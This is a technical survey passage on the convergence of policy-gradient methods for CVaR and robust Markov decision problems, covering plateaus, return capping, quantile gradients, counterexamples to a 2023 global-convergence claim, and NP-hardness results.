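G(π) is the first-order gap, as before. The coverage ratio C is the largest ratio, over all states, between the optimal policy's visit frequency and the current policy's. Both frequencies use distorted transition probabilities, given by the worst-case reweighting that defines the current policy's risk. The residuals ε_L and ε_U are new, and they can be positive at a stationary point.

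The policy residual, ε_L, arises because each policy has its own worst-case reweighting. For a single decision under CVaR it comes to

ε_L = |t − t*| · |1 − W|,

where t and t* are the thresholds at which the worst fraction α begins for the current and the optimal policy. To get W, take the multipliers that the current policy's worst case puts on each outcome, apply them to the optimal policy's probabilities, and add up the result. If the multipliers were valid for both policies, W would be 1. In a longer process, ε_L averages such products over the states that the agent visits.

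The rules for which reweightings are allowed may depend non-linearly on the policy. The gradient captures that dependence only to first order, and the constraint residual, ε_U, measures the resulting error. CVaR's rule, that no multiplier may exceed 1/α, does not depend on the policy, so ε_U is zero.

For the ordinary average, the only allowed multiplier is 1, so W is always 1 and both residuals are zero. The bound then becomes the gradient domination inequality for expected cost.

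Under CVaR, W can be as large as 1/α, so the bound on ε_L grows like 1/α. Suppose α = 0.1 and the agent nearly always chooses an arm that costs 1 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, for a CVaR of about 0.5. A better arm always costs 0.2. The current threshold is 0, so the multiplier on a cost of 0.2 is 10. This gives W = 10 and ε_L = 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, although no cost exceeds 1 and the true gap is about 0.3. The true gap does not grow like 1/α, because it can never exceed the range of the objective. In the bandit of Huang and colleagues, the gap on the plateau is 0.5 whether α is 0.1 or 0.01, and greater risk aversion changes only how many policies are stuck there.

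### Is the bound ever exact?

A bound this loose might be hiding a better theorem, one without residuals. Huang and colleagues rule that out by exhibiting a problem in which the two sides are equal. One arm always costs 1, the other costs 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and α = 0.5. The second arm is optimal with a CVaR of 0.2. They consider the policy that plays the first arm with probability 4/9, for which CVaR is 1, and calculate a gradient of zero and a residual of 0.8, which is exactly the gap. (Their figures carry a factor γ because the cost arrives one step later.)

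The choice of 4/9 is unfortunate because it makes the probability of a cost of 1 exactly 0.5, which puts the policy at the kink where the plateau begins. CVaR is flat just above 4/9 but has a slope of 1.8 just below it, so the gradient is zero only from the flat side, and playing the first arm slightly less often would lower CVaR. Just above 4/9, the gradient is zero and the residual exceeds 0.8 by an arbitrarily small amount.

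Their first bandit gives equality without this problem. At θ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the worst case puts all its weight on costs of 1. Arm 2 never costs 1, so W = 0. The thresholds are 1 and 0.5, and the residual is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which equals the gap. The same holds throughout the interior of the plateau. A general bound of this form therefore needs the residual, even though the residual is well above the gap for many problems. For arms A and B, for instance, the residual is 0.3 and the gap is 0.1.

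### What more steps cannot remove

If the objective is L-smooth, Huang and colleagues show that T steps of projected gradient descent with step size 1/L visit at least one policy whose optimality gap is at most

C · √(32|S|L / ((1 − γ)T)) + ε_L + ε_U,

where |S| is the number of states and C is now the largest coverage ratio during the run. With 50 states, L = 10, γ = 0.9 and C = 1, the square root falls to 0.1 after 16 million steps, and halving it again takes four times as many. The residuals do not depend on T. As T goes to infinity they are all that remains, and the theorem allows the best policy of an endless run to miss the optimum by that much.

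The formula is too favourable because the bound it rests on also multiplies the residuals by C, which is at least 1, so the remainder should be C(ε_L + ε_U). The smoothness assumption is also strong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that CVaR is not smooth in general and assume that the worst-case multipliers and thresholds change smoothly with the policy, but in their own bandit the threshold jumps from 0.5 to 1 at θ = 0.125.

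### A cautious route where no caution was needed

Huang and colleagues also tested nested CVaR on Cliffwalk, a standard 4-by-12 grid. The agent walks from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner, and each move costs 1. The cells between the two corners are a cliff, and entering it costs 100. In a second version, the row above the cliff is slippery, so an agent walking there sometimes slides off.

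Estimating the gradient is itself hard, because the formula requires episodes generated with the worst-case transition probabilities, and the agent's episodes come only from the actual ones. The obvious correction multiplies the weights of all the steps so far. At α = 0.25 each weight can be as large as 4, so the product can reach 67 million over the 13 moves of the shortest route. With this correction the gradient diverged on the full grid, and learning succeeded only on a 2 by 4 grid. Huang and colleagues instead estimate how much more often the worst-case process visits each state than the actual process does, and this worked on the full grid.

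As expected, on the slippery grid the agent with α = 1 took the shortest path and often fell, while the agent with α = 0.25 went along the top row. On the ordinary grid, only the agent's own choices are random, so the shortest path is optimal at every α, but the agent with α = 0.25 still took a longer route.

The agent's early behaviour probably explains this. An untrained agent picks one of four directions at random, so beside the cliff it steps off with probability 0.25. At α = 0.25, the worst quarter of its next steps is all falls, so nested CVaR treats a fall as certain. The agent therefore learns to stay away from the edge before it learns to walk straight. Once it reliably follows a higher row, it could shorten its route only by passing through policies that sometimes fall. The experiment doesn't establish whether the final policy is a true local minimum or a point where softmax updates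 had almost stopped. The loss was small, since a direct route along a higher row takes 15 or 17 moves instead of 13.

### Should the agent's own randomness count as risk?

The trouble on the ordinary grid comes from how Huang and colleagues define nested risk. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (Luo and Delage, 2026) distinguishes two conventions. Huang and colleagues apply the risk measure to everything random in a step, including the agent's choice of action. The other convention applies it to the consequences of each action separately, then takes the ordinary average over the actions.

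Averaging over actions removes the plateau. At α = 0.1, arm 1 alone has a CVaR of 1 and arm 2 has 0.5, so the objective becomes

θ · 1 + (1 − θ) · 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5θ,

and gradient descent reaches arm 2 from every start. On the ordinary Cliffwalk grid, where only the agent is random, the objective turns into the plain average cost for every α. The two conventions agree on any policy that never randomises, and for CVaR some such policy is optimal, so the best achievable value is the same.

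Under the averaging convention, Luo and Delage prove that a simple softmax update converges to the optimal value. The update raises each action's score in proportion to the action's probability and its advantage over the policy's own value, using risk-sensitive values but no distorted transitions. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, exact values, a positive weight on every state and a step size of at most (1 − γ)/5. Its proof follows Agarwal and colleagues' proof for ordinary costs, and neither gives a convergence rate. According to Luo and Delage, Yu and Ying also use the averaging convention, which helps explain how they obtained a global guarantee for a nested objective.

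The convention matters if the final policy still randomises. A policy that picks between the two arms with a fair coin scores 0.75 under the averaging convention, but its CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes is 1. The averaging convention is also specific to nested risk. Static CVaR is computed from the distribution of the total cost, which includes the effects of the agent's own choices.

### Learning only from the worst episodes

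The standard policy gradient method for static CVaR, due to Tamar and colleagues (2015), runs a batch of N episodes and sorts them by total cost. It keeps the αN most expensive ones and computes

(1/(αN)) · Σ (Zᵢ − t̂) · Σ ∇log π(a|s),

where the outer sum runs over the episodes it kept, the inner sum over the steps of each, and t̂ is the estimated threshold. A descent step makes the actions in these episodes less likely, in proportion to each episode's excess over the threshold.

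With α = 0.05 and a batch of 400, only the 20 worst episodes influence the update. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the 380 discarded episodes include all the successes. Because good episodes never rank among the worst 5%, an agent may find an excellent strategy in half of its episodes and learn nothing from it, a problem they call "blindness to success".

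The problem is worse if the kept episodes all cost the same, because each excess Zᵢ − t̂ is then zero, and so is the whole estimate. Greenberg and colleagues define a tail barrier of width β as the case where the worst fraction β of outcomes all have the same cost. Any barrier wider than α puts the policy on a plateau, which they identify with the one Huang and colleagues observed. Earlier analyses often missed the plateau because they assumed continuous rewards.

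Sampling error offers a way out, if a batch happens to contain so few bad episodes that better ones enter the tail. Greenberg and colleagues bound the probability that this happens within n updates by

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the probability of escape is below 10⁻⁷ even after a million updates. Larger batches, the usual remedy for a noisy gradient, make escape less likely because they estimate the true gradient, which is zero, more accurately. With batches of 20, the bound on the probability of escape in a single update is 0.2.

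Their test problem, the Guarded Maze, shows the effect in practice. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. Crossing the zone therefore loses the agent 6.4 points on average, but about 76 on average in the worst 5% of crossings. The short path has the best average return, while the long path has the best CVaR at α = 0.05. During training with the standard method, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but the optimiser received none of those episodes. In most updates, the agent had wandered in all the worst episodes until the step penalty reached its 32-point limit, so the gradient was zero.

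### Soft risk and dangerous conditions

Greenberg and colleagues combine two changes. The first, soft risk, trains with a level α′ that starts at 1 and falls steadily to α over the first 80% of training. At α′ = 1 every episode counts, and no tail barrier can be wider than α′. The second samples dangerous conditions more often, for example by raising the guard's frequency and fee, and reweights the episodes to correct for this. Such sampling requires control over the training environment, as in a simulator.

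In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when the sampling and soft risk were combined. With the sampling alone, it still overlooked the long path, and with soft risk alone, it learned the short one. In a driving game at α = 0.01, the combination reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% relative to the baselines, while the standard CVaR method did worse on that measure than a method that ignored risk.

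Sampling from the tail makes the gradient estimate less noisy. In the ideal case, Greenberg and colleagues show, it cuts the variance at least by a factor of α. But with exact reweighting the expected gradient is unchanged, so every plateau and every local minimum stays where it was. That fits the failure of sampling on its own. (Their algorithm limits the correction weights to between 1/5 and 5, so very dangerous episodes can keep some extra influence. This may contribute to the success of the combination.)

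Soft risk changes the landscape only temporarily, and the result depends on where the early phase leads. In the bandit of Huang and colleagues, it leads to arm 2, the right choice. If arm 1 instead costs 1 with probability 0.3 rather than 0.8, it has the lower average cost, 0.3, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1, so arm 2 is still the right choice. The early phase now moves the policy towards arm 1. If the policy comes to always choose arm 1, no later value of α′ brings it back, because the slope pushes the policy towards arm 1 while α′ is above 0.3 and is zero below that. Training then ends with the worst possible CVaR, as it would for an agent that settled on the short path through the maze.

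### Capping returns

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep all the episodes and stop rewarding success beyond a certain point. In terms of costs, an episode cheaper than a floor t counts as costing t, and the agent minimises the average of max(Z, t). (The paper maximises returns, so its floor on costs is a cap on returns.)

Since max(Z, t) = t + (Z − t)₊, minimising its average for a fixed t is the same as minimising h_t(π), the expression inside the threshold formula for CVaR. Let t* be the threshold of a CVaR-optimal policy π*. If π minimises h_t at t = t*, then

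CVaR(π) ≤ h_t*(π) ≤ h_t*(π*) = CVaR(π*),

so π is CVaR-optimal too. For a fixed floor this is an ordinary expected-cost problem, provided the state records the cost so far, and an ordinary algorithm can use every episode.

Nobody knows t* in advance, however, so Mead and colleagues gradually move the floor towards the current policy's own threshold, subject to a maximum. The maximum matters because the current threshold on the plateau of the bandit is 1, and with a floor of 1 every episode counts as 1 and the gradient is still zero. With a maximum of 0.9, the objective is 0.9 + 0.08θ, which has a slope of 0.08. Once θ drops below 0.125, the policy's threshold becomes 0.5, the floor moves down towards it, and the slope rises to 0.4. The CVaR of any policy is a safe maximum in the sense that it is never below t*. Mead and colleagues usually set the maximum slightly below the CVaR of a policy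 that does nothing.

They tested the method on a harder version of the Guarded Maze, without the limit on step costs, using six runs per method at α = 0.05:

| Method | Long path | Short path | Never reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO on the worst episodes only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a betting game where each bet wins with probability 0.8, training with the standard gradient produced a policy that bet nothing and had a CVaR near zero, while return capping found a cautious but profitable strategy.

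These results depend heavily on the floor. In both mazes that Mead and colleagues tried, setting it to t*, the value for which the theorem holds, produced poor policies that took the short path. A much higher floor worked better. In the continuous maze, t* was 3.7 points and the successful setting was 151, just below the 161 points that an agent loses by never reaching the target. Mead and colleagues suggest that a high floor makes the agent indifferent to the length of its route at first, so it keeps exploring until it finds the long path. The equivalence theorem establishes which policy is best for a given floor but doesn't address whether a neural network trained by gradient steps will find it.

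Moving the floor also does not remove the local minima of the joint problem over policy and threshold, such as "always A" in the earlier bandit.

### Quantile gradients

CVaR is the average of the value-at-risk over all levels from 0 to α. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use this to write the objective as a weighted sum of CVaR and that average. The two are equal, so the objective is unchanged, but they lead to different updates. For the CVaR part, the algorithm uses the worst episodes as before. For the other part, it learns the quantiles of the future return in each state, which it can do from every step of every episode. It then draws a level between 0 and α for each episode, adjusts that level according to the rewards so far, and favours actions that do well against the quantile at that level.

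In a maze at α = 0.1, with ten runs and only 20 episodes per update, the standard CVaR gradient failed, while the new method settled quickly on the long path. Return capping earned high returns but did not take the long path in every run. This comparison may understate return capping's performance, because Luo and Delage gave it the optimal policy's threshold, a setting that had worked badly in mazes for Mead and colleagues. In a lunar landing task where landing on one half of the ground gave a noisy bonus with mean zero, only the new method learned to land almost always on the other half. In a pendulum-balancing task, the standard gradient also avoided the noisy region but learned slowly.

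On a plateau, the exact gradient of the added term would not help, because all the worst quantiles are equal there and their average is as flat as CVaR itself. The added term can help only if the algorithm's quantile updates differ from that exact gradient. Luo and Delage leave open whether these updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary start. They suggest reducing the weight of the added term to zero during training, and note that the method then has the same convergence properties as the standard CVaR gradient.

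## Are worst-case objectives better behaved than risk-averse ones?

Whether worst-case objectives are better behaved depends on what differs between the models. If only the costs are uncertain, the worst-case objective is convex in the occupancy measure, and gradient descent can approach the best policy. If the transition probabilities are uncertain, the objective can have bad local minima, as CVaR does, and for some uncertainty sets finding even a roughly optimal policy is computationally intractable. A 2023 paper claimed otherwise, but two later papers refuted the claim.

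### Why uncertain costs do no harm

When there is only one decision, the robust objective is always convex in the action probabilities, because the cost under each model is linear in them and the uncertainty set is the same for every policy. Under CVaR, the allowed reweightings depend on the policy.

With many decisions, suppose that the transition probabilities are known and the cost table c belongs to a set C. The robust objective is then

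max over c in C of Σ_{s,a} λ_π(s, a) c(s, a),

a maximum of functions that are linear in the occupancy measure. It is therefore one of the convex objectives for which gradient domination holds. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, by Kitamura and colleagues (2026), shows that the two classes are the same, because any convex function is the maximum of its tangents.

Conflicting cost tables cause no trouble. Suppose action 1 costs 0 under one table and 1 under the other, and action 2 the reverse. An agent that plays action 1 with probability p has a worst-case cost of max(p, 1 − p). At p = 0.5 the tables tie and their gradients point in opposite directions, so descent stops at the policy with the lowest worst-case cost.

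When several cost tables tie for the worst case, a policy is stationary if some weighted average of their gradients offers no improvement. If the tables share the same transitions, that average is the gradient for the averaged cost table, so the policy is also stationary in the ordinary problem with those averaged costs. If episodes can start in every state, the policy is optimal in that problem. No other policy then has a lower averaged cost, so every other policy has at least as high a cost under at least one of the tied tables.

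The argument fails when the transition models differ. Each model gives the same policy a different occupancy measure, so no single change of variables makes all the costs linear. The average of the gradients under two models is generally not the gradient under any one model, and a policy where that average is zero need not be optimal for any one model or for the worst case.

### Rectangular sets

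How much this matters depends on how the transition probabilities in different states are linked. The worst case can be thought of as an adversary who picks the model after seeing the policy. In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary picks the next-state probabilities separately for every state-action pair. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary picks separately for each state, but chooses the probabilities for all actions in that state together.

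Suppose a good state has cost 0 and an absorbing bad state has cost 1 per period. Under model 1, the first action keeps the agent in the good state and the second leads to the bad one. Under model 2, the actions swap roles. These two models form an s-rectangular set because only the good state has uncertain transitions. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in the good state and always takes the same action has a worst-case cost of 9. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin each period lowers it to 8.18. In the sa-rectangular version, the adversary can make both actions lead to the bad state, so every policy has a worst-case cost of 9.

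In a third kind, r-rectangular sets, each next-state distribution is a fixed mixture of r uncertain factors, which the adversary picks independently. The sa-rectangular sets are a special case of r-rectangular sets. Neither the s-rectangular class nor the r-rectangular class contains the other.

Dynamic programming works for all three kinds. The adversary can find the worst case one state at a time, and the resulting model is the worst one from every starting state. Kitamura and colleagues cite algorithms that find a nearly optimal policy for such sets in polynomial time.

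Rectangular uncertainty sets lead to more cautious policies because they ignore the links that data often create between the transition probabilities of different states. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that the smallest confidence regions around a maximum likelihood estimate are asymptotically ellipsoids, which are not rectangular. They cite Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), who found in a machine replacement problem that enlarging the confidence region to an s-rectangular set produced policies that cost up to 30% more under the true model, and that enlarging it to an sa-rectangular set produced policies that cost up to 60% more.

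### The 2023 claim

Gradient descent seemed to offer a way to use linked models. In *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023) proposed an algorithm with two loops. The inner loop finds a model that is close to the worst one for the current policy, within a tolerance that shrinks over time. The outer loop takes a projected gradient step to lower the policy's cost under that model.

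They claimed that this works for any compact set of transition models, provided that episodes can start in every state. According to their theorem, on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy updates are enough to find a policy within ε of the optimum. The theorem assumes that the inner loop succeeds, though they acknowledged that this could be NP-hard for non-rectangular sets. If the set is a short list of models, the inner loop is easy, because the algorithm can evaluate the policy under each one.

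In experiments on randomly generated problems, with 50 instances of each type, the algorithm's error fell to zero. All of these problems had sa-rectangular or s-rectangular uncertainty sets, so the correct answer could be computed by robust dynamic programming for comparison. An inventory management test compared the algorithm only with a gradient method that ignored model uncertainty. Neither test could have shown whether the algorithm fails on a small set of linked models.

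### Two models and a strict local minimum

In November 2025 such a failure appeared in print. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, constructed a problem with only two transition models in which a suboptimal policy is a strict local minimum. The agent first chooses left or right, which takes it to one of two rooms, and there it chooses up or down. The cost depends on the two choices:

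| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | −1 | 1 |

Under model 1, left leads to room 1 and right to room 2. Under model 2, the rooms are swapped. A policy can act differently in the two rooms, but the room alone does not identify the first choice.

Let q be the probability of going right, and let a and b be the probabilities of choosing up in rooms 1 and 2. The expected costs are

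model 1: (1 − q)a + q(1 − 2b)

model 2: (1 − q)b + q(1 − 2a).

The best policy goes right and then up in either room, and its cost is −1. The policy "left, then down" has a cost of 0 under both models. The average of the two models' costs is q + (a + b)(1 − 3q)/2, which is positive after any small change to this policy. The worst-case cost is the larger of the two, so it is at least the average, and "left, then down" is therefore a strict local minimum of the worst-case cost.

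This bad stationary point remains even if episodes start in different states. In this example every episode starts before the first choice, and earlier examples showed that a single starting state can cause bad stationary points even in ordinary problems. Suppose instead that 5% of episodes start in each room. At "left, then down", choosing up in room 2 now lowers the cost under model 1 by 0.1 per unit of b, but raises the cost under model 2 by 0.95 per unit. For room 1, the effects under the two models are swapped. Each model has a direction that lowers its cost, but moving in that direction raises the cost under the other model by more.

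An agent that remembered its first choice would avoid the conflict, because its cost could be the same under both models. Li notes that the best policy may depend on the past when the models are linked, but considers only policies without memory because storing the full history can take exponential space.

### Two towns and a toll road

In April 2026, Kitamura and colleagues published a three-state counterexample that directly satisfies the 2023 paper's condition on starting states. States 1 and 2 are connected by one route in each direction. One route is free, and the other passes through state 3, where leaving incurs a cost of 1. Under model 1, the route from state 1 to state 2 passes through state 3. Under model 2, the route from state 2 to state 1 does.

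The agent has two actions, "free" and "toll". Each takes the road of that name, or stays put if the agent is already at that road's far end. Episodes start in each town with probability 0.45 and in the booth with probability 0.1, and γ is 0.9.

An agent that always chooses "free" pays only when it starts in the booth, so its expected cost is 0.1, the lowest possible under either model. An agent that always chooses "toll" pays 1 if it starts in the booth and nothing if it starts at the far end of the toll road. If it starts at the near end, it pays one period later, which discounting reduces to 0.9. Its expected cost is 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505 under both models.

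"Always toll" is nevertheless a strict local minimum. The table shows how its cost starts to change, per unit of probability, when the agent shifts from "toll" to "free" in one town:

| Town where the shift occurs | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | −0.04 | +7.33 |
| Town 2 | +7.33 | −0.04 |

Under model 1, the agent passes through town 1 at most once, on its way to the toll road. Choosing "free" there delays the payment by one period, which saves very little. The agent ends up in town 2, where it spends about 9.05 of the 10 discounted periods in an average episode. Choosing "free" there sends it back to town 1, and it will then pay the toll again. Under model 2, the towns swap roles.

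If the agent shifts a small probability x in town 1 and y in town 2, the average cost over the two models rises by about 3.64(x + y), and the larger of the two costs rises by at least as much. To reach "always free", the agent must pass through policies that drive in circles and pay repeatedly. The worst-case cost along the straight path, where the agent chooses "free" with the same probability in both towns, is:

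| Probability of "free" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case cost | 0.505 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 1.49 | 0.81 | 0.1 |

Suppose gradient descent starts from "always toll". The two models tie there, so the algorithm may use either gradient or an average of them. With the gradient of model 1 and a step size of 0.01, the probability of "free" in town 1 rises to 0.0002. Model 2 is then the worse one, and its gradient moves that probability back to zero while raising the probability of "free" in town 2 to 0.0002. The next step reverses this. Kitamura and colleagues prove that for any small enough step size η, no action probability ever moves more than 3η from its starting value.

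The example refutes the stated rate of convergence and also shows that gradient domination fails for every constant, since at "always toll" the first-order gap is zero while the optimality gap is 0.405. "Always free" is optimal under both models, and they differ only in which small changes to the policy help.

### Where the proof went wrong

Kitamura and colleagues also found the faulty step in the 2023 proof. For each worst-case model, the ordinary theory bounds the optimality gap by a constant times the first-order improvement, which is the inner product of −∇J with the change from the current policy to a better one. The best change differs between models, but Wang, Ho and Petrik needed a common one to average the gradients. They replaced each change with a positive multiple of the all-ones vector, arguing that its entries are at least as large.

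Larger entries increase an inner product only if the other vector is non-negative. Here costs are non-negative, so every entry of ∇J is non-negative and every entry of −∇J is at most zero. The replacement therefore lowers the inner product, and the inequality is in the wrong direction.

An example with a single decision shows the error. Suppose the two actions cost 0.2 and 0.6, and the agent always takes the second. Switching to the first changes the action probabilities by (1, −1). The inner product of this change with the negative costs, (−0.2, −0.6), is 0.4, which is the true improvement. The proof replaces the change with (1, 1), which gives −0.8, so its bound becomes 0.4 ≤ −0.8. In general, the proof bounds a non-negative optimality gap by a number that is never positive, and this bound can hold only if the gap is zero.

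An earlier (2025) paper by Kitamura and other colleagues reached the same false conclusion with a different argument. It correctly showed that the gap is at most a constant times the smallest improvement indicated by the gradient for any single worst-case model. It then replaced the individual gradients with their weighted averages, which can indicate a far smaller improvement. In the toll example, the gradient for each model indicates an improvement of 0.04, but the average of the two gradients indicates none. An erratum to that paper acknowledged the errors in both proofs but gave no counterexample.

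### Even a rough approximation can be hard

A better algorithm might escape such traps, but Li proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with only two transition models, whether or not the policy may randomise. An efficient algorithm for this problem would also give efficient algorithms for many other problems for which none is known.

The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. In the simplest version, the agent decides for each number whether to add it to the cost under model 1 or model 2. The worst-case cost is the larger of the two sums, which can equal half the total if and only if an equal split exists. An agent that randomises could get an expected cost of half the total under both models, even without an equal split, by assigning each number with a fair coin flip. Li's second construction prevents this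 by adding another decision after each assignment, so that randomising the assignment incurs an extra cost.

That result concerns the exact optimum. Kitamura and colleagues show that approximation can be just as hard when the list of models is longer. For any fixed γ, finding a policy within ε of the optimum is NP-hard for every

ε < 0.5γ³/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 the limit is about 3.6, on a scale where no policy can cost more than 10.

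Their construction starts from a logical formula such as "(x or not y or z) and (not x or y or w)". Each bracket, or clause, contains three variables, some of them negated. Deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is a classic NP-hard problem. The robust problem has one transition model per clause:

- Under the model for a clause, the agent moves from the start to that clause's state.
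- It picks one of the clause's three variables and moves to that variable's state.
- There it chooses "true" or "false". If the choice satisfies the clause, it pays nothing. Otherwise it pays 1 per period for ever.

Many clauses can share a variable, and the agent must use the same probabilities in that variable's state whichever clause it came from. If some assignment satisfies the formula, a policy that follows it has a worst-case cost of zero. If none does, rounding any policy's probabilities to "true" or "false" gives an assignment that makes all three literals in some clause false. For each of that clause's three variables, the policy therefore makes the wrong choice with probability at least one half. Costs start after three moves, so the worst-case cost is at least 0.5γ³/(1 − γ). An algorithm that always got within less than this amount of the optimum could determine whether the formula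 is satisfiable.

A policy that chooses "true" or "false" with equal probability in every variable's state achieves exactly this limit, with a cost of 3.645 under every model, whatever the formula. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for this family of problems can guarantee a smaller error than this policy, which ignores the formula.

Older hardness results left more room for hope. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that merely computing a policy's worst-case cost is NP-hard for general sets, so a theorem that assumes access to the worst-case model seemed to avoid the difficulty. Here the worst-case cost and its gradient are both easy to compute, by solving one set of linear equations for each model. The difficulty lies entirely in finding the policy. It follows that gradient descent cannot reach a nearly optimal policy in polynomially many steps, again unless P = NP. (The construction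 uses a single starting state, but Kitamura and colleagues note that a small chance of starting elsewhere preserves the hardness for a somewhat smaller ε.)

A second result combines two kinds of uncertainty, neither of which makes the problem hard on its own. If the transition set is sa-rectangular and the costs come from a finite list of tables, approximation to within ε is NP-hard for every ε below γ²/(2(2 − γ)), or about 0.37 at γ = 0.9. The adversary can choose any clause as the agent's next state, but each cost table gives one clause the highest cost, so the choice of table links the transitions again. Safety constraints create a problem of this type when an agent must keep several costs below given limits under every transition model. Even deciding whether any policy satisfies all the constraints is then NP-hard.

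### Two conditions that restore the guarantee

Kitamura and colleagues prove that gradient domination holds, with the same constant D as for ordinary costs, if episodes can start in every state and the uncertainty set satisfies either of two conditions:

- For every policy, all the worst-case models share the same transition probabilities.
- For every policy, one of the worst-case models assigns each action in each state a cost at least as high as every other worst-case model does. Kitamura and colleagues call this table of costs a robust action-value function.

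If the models share transitions, the earlier averaging argument works whatever the costs. A robust action-value function also rules out conflict between the worst-case models, and neither condition implies the other. With such a function, all the worst-case models agree on the current policy's cost from each state, so an action that looks better than the current policy under the most pessimistic action-value table also looks better under all the others.

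Both conditions fail for "always toll". The two models tie but have different transitions, and neither has the higher action costs throughout. Under model 1, choosing "toll" costs 0.9 in town 1 and nothing in town 2, and under model 2 it is the other way round. ("Free" costs 0.81 in both towns under both models.)

| Type of uncertainty | Does gradient domination hold? |
|---|---|
| Costs only, including all objectives convex in the occupancy measure | Yes, by shared transitions |
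| A penalty on the adversary that makes the worst-case model unique | Yes, by both conditions |
| sa-rectangular or r-rectangular transitions | Yes, by a robust action-value function |
| s-rectangular transitions | Open, according to Kitamura and colleagues |
| A finite list of linked transition models | Not in general |
| sa-rectangular transitions with a finite list of cost tables | Not with a polynomial constant, unless P = NP |

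Shared transitions are a stronger requirement than they seem. Li shows that if a finite set of transition models has a unique worst case for every policy, then the same model is the worst for all policies, and the robust problem reduces to an ordinary one under that model. If two policies had different worst-case models, gradually changing one policy into the other would produce a policy for which two models tie, contradicting uniqueness. The condition can hold for infinite sets, but Li considers it hard to verify without dynamic programming.

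Penalising the adversary for moving away from a reference model can ensure that each policy has only one worst model, provided the set of models is convex and the penalty is steep enough. This works even without rectangularity. But the resulting guarantee is for the penalised objective, which gives less weight to models far from the reference and so can understate how badly the policy performs under the worst model in the set.

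Enlarging the uncertainty set can also make it rectangular. In the toll example, let the adversary choose which model applies in each town separately. It can then charge the agent for leaving either town, and the worst-case cost of "always toll" rises from 0.505 to 4.79. Choosing "free" more often now lowers the cost in both towns, so descent leaves the trap. "Always free" still costs 0.1, so the enlargement does no harm here, but in the machine replacement problem it led to policies with higher costs.

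When either condition holds, the number of updates needed for an error of ε is of order

|A|⁴|S|² / (ε⁴ (min μ)⁴ (1 − γ)¹⁸).

With ten equally likely starting states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, Kitamura and colleagues' bound is about 10²⁵, ignoring constants. They don't know whether it can be improved. For ordinary costs, they cite a bound that grows only as 1/ε.

### The s-rectangular case

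Dynamic programming can solve s-rectangular problems efficiently, but this does not guarantee that gradient descent finds the best policy. Neither of the two conditions holds for all s-rectangular sets. In the example with the good and bad states, both models are tied for worst when the agent chooses its action by tossing a fair coin, and the action with the higher cost differs between them. The coin toss is still the best policy, and Kitamura and colleagues calculate that gradient domination holds throughout with a constant of 1. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for gradient domination.

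In April 2026, they listed whether descent converges for s-rectangular sets as an open question and conjectured that it does. The s-rectangular experiments of Wang, Ho and Petrik, in which the error fell to zero, are consistent with this conjecture, though random test problems may miss rare cases where descent gets stuck.

Li had already sketched a possible proof for convex, compact s-rectangular sets. The idea is to shrink the adversary's set slightly in each state and round off its flat sides. A linear function reaches its maximum at only one point of a rounded set, so the dynamic programming equation should give a unique worst-case model for every policy. Gradient domination then follows. Its constant does not depend on the amount of rounding, so the bound should still hold as the rounded set approaches the original one. This last step uses the Moreau envelope, which changes continuously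 with the set.

Requiring a convex set loses no generality here. In each state the adversary maximises a linear function, so adding all weighted averages of the available choices leaves every policy's worst-case cost unchanged.

Li says in a remark that this approach "could be used" but doesn't carry it out. The argument looks promising, but a full proof would need to handle policies for which several next states have equal value. The adversary is then indifferent between those states, and the worst-case model may not be unique even after the rounding.

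### What remains of the results for non-rectangular sets

The correction affects only one of the two kinds of results in the paper by Li, Kuhn and Sutter. The results on computing the worst-case cost of a fixed policy still stand, because they do not rely on gradient domination in the policy. One algorithm adds random noise to the adversary's gradient steps to escape local maxima. It approaches the true worst case, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters. A second algorithm is deterministic and faster, and its error bound depends on how far the uncertainty set is from being s-rectangular.

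The second kind concerns finding the best policy. Li, Kuhn and Sutter claim that an algorithm alternating between worst-case evaluation and policy updates comes within ε of the optimum after order 1/ε⁴ updates. They present it as the first complete method of its kind for non-rectangular sets. The convergence claim rests on a lemma that asserts gradient domination. Kitamura and colleagues list the paper among those that assumed this property too broadly, but they do not examine its proof.

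The weak point in the lemma's proof seems to be its treatment of ties between worst-case models. At a nearly stationary policy, the theory guarantees that some weighted average of the worst-case gradients is small, but the proof proceeds as if the gradient of a single worst-case model were small. Slopes of −1 and 1 average to zero, although neither is small, and this is the situation at "always toll".

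The two counterexamples do not refute the global guarantee for convex non-rectangular sets, such as the ellipsoids that motivated the paper, though the guarantee still lacks a valid proof for such sets. Both examples use only two models, and both traps disappear if the set also includes the averages of those models. In the toll example, the worst model for "always toll" then becomes the even average, under which either road may have the toll in any period. The cost rises to about 3.17, and choosing "free" more often lowers it.

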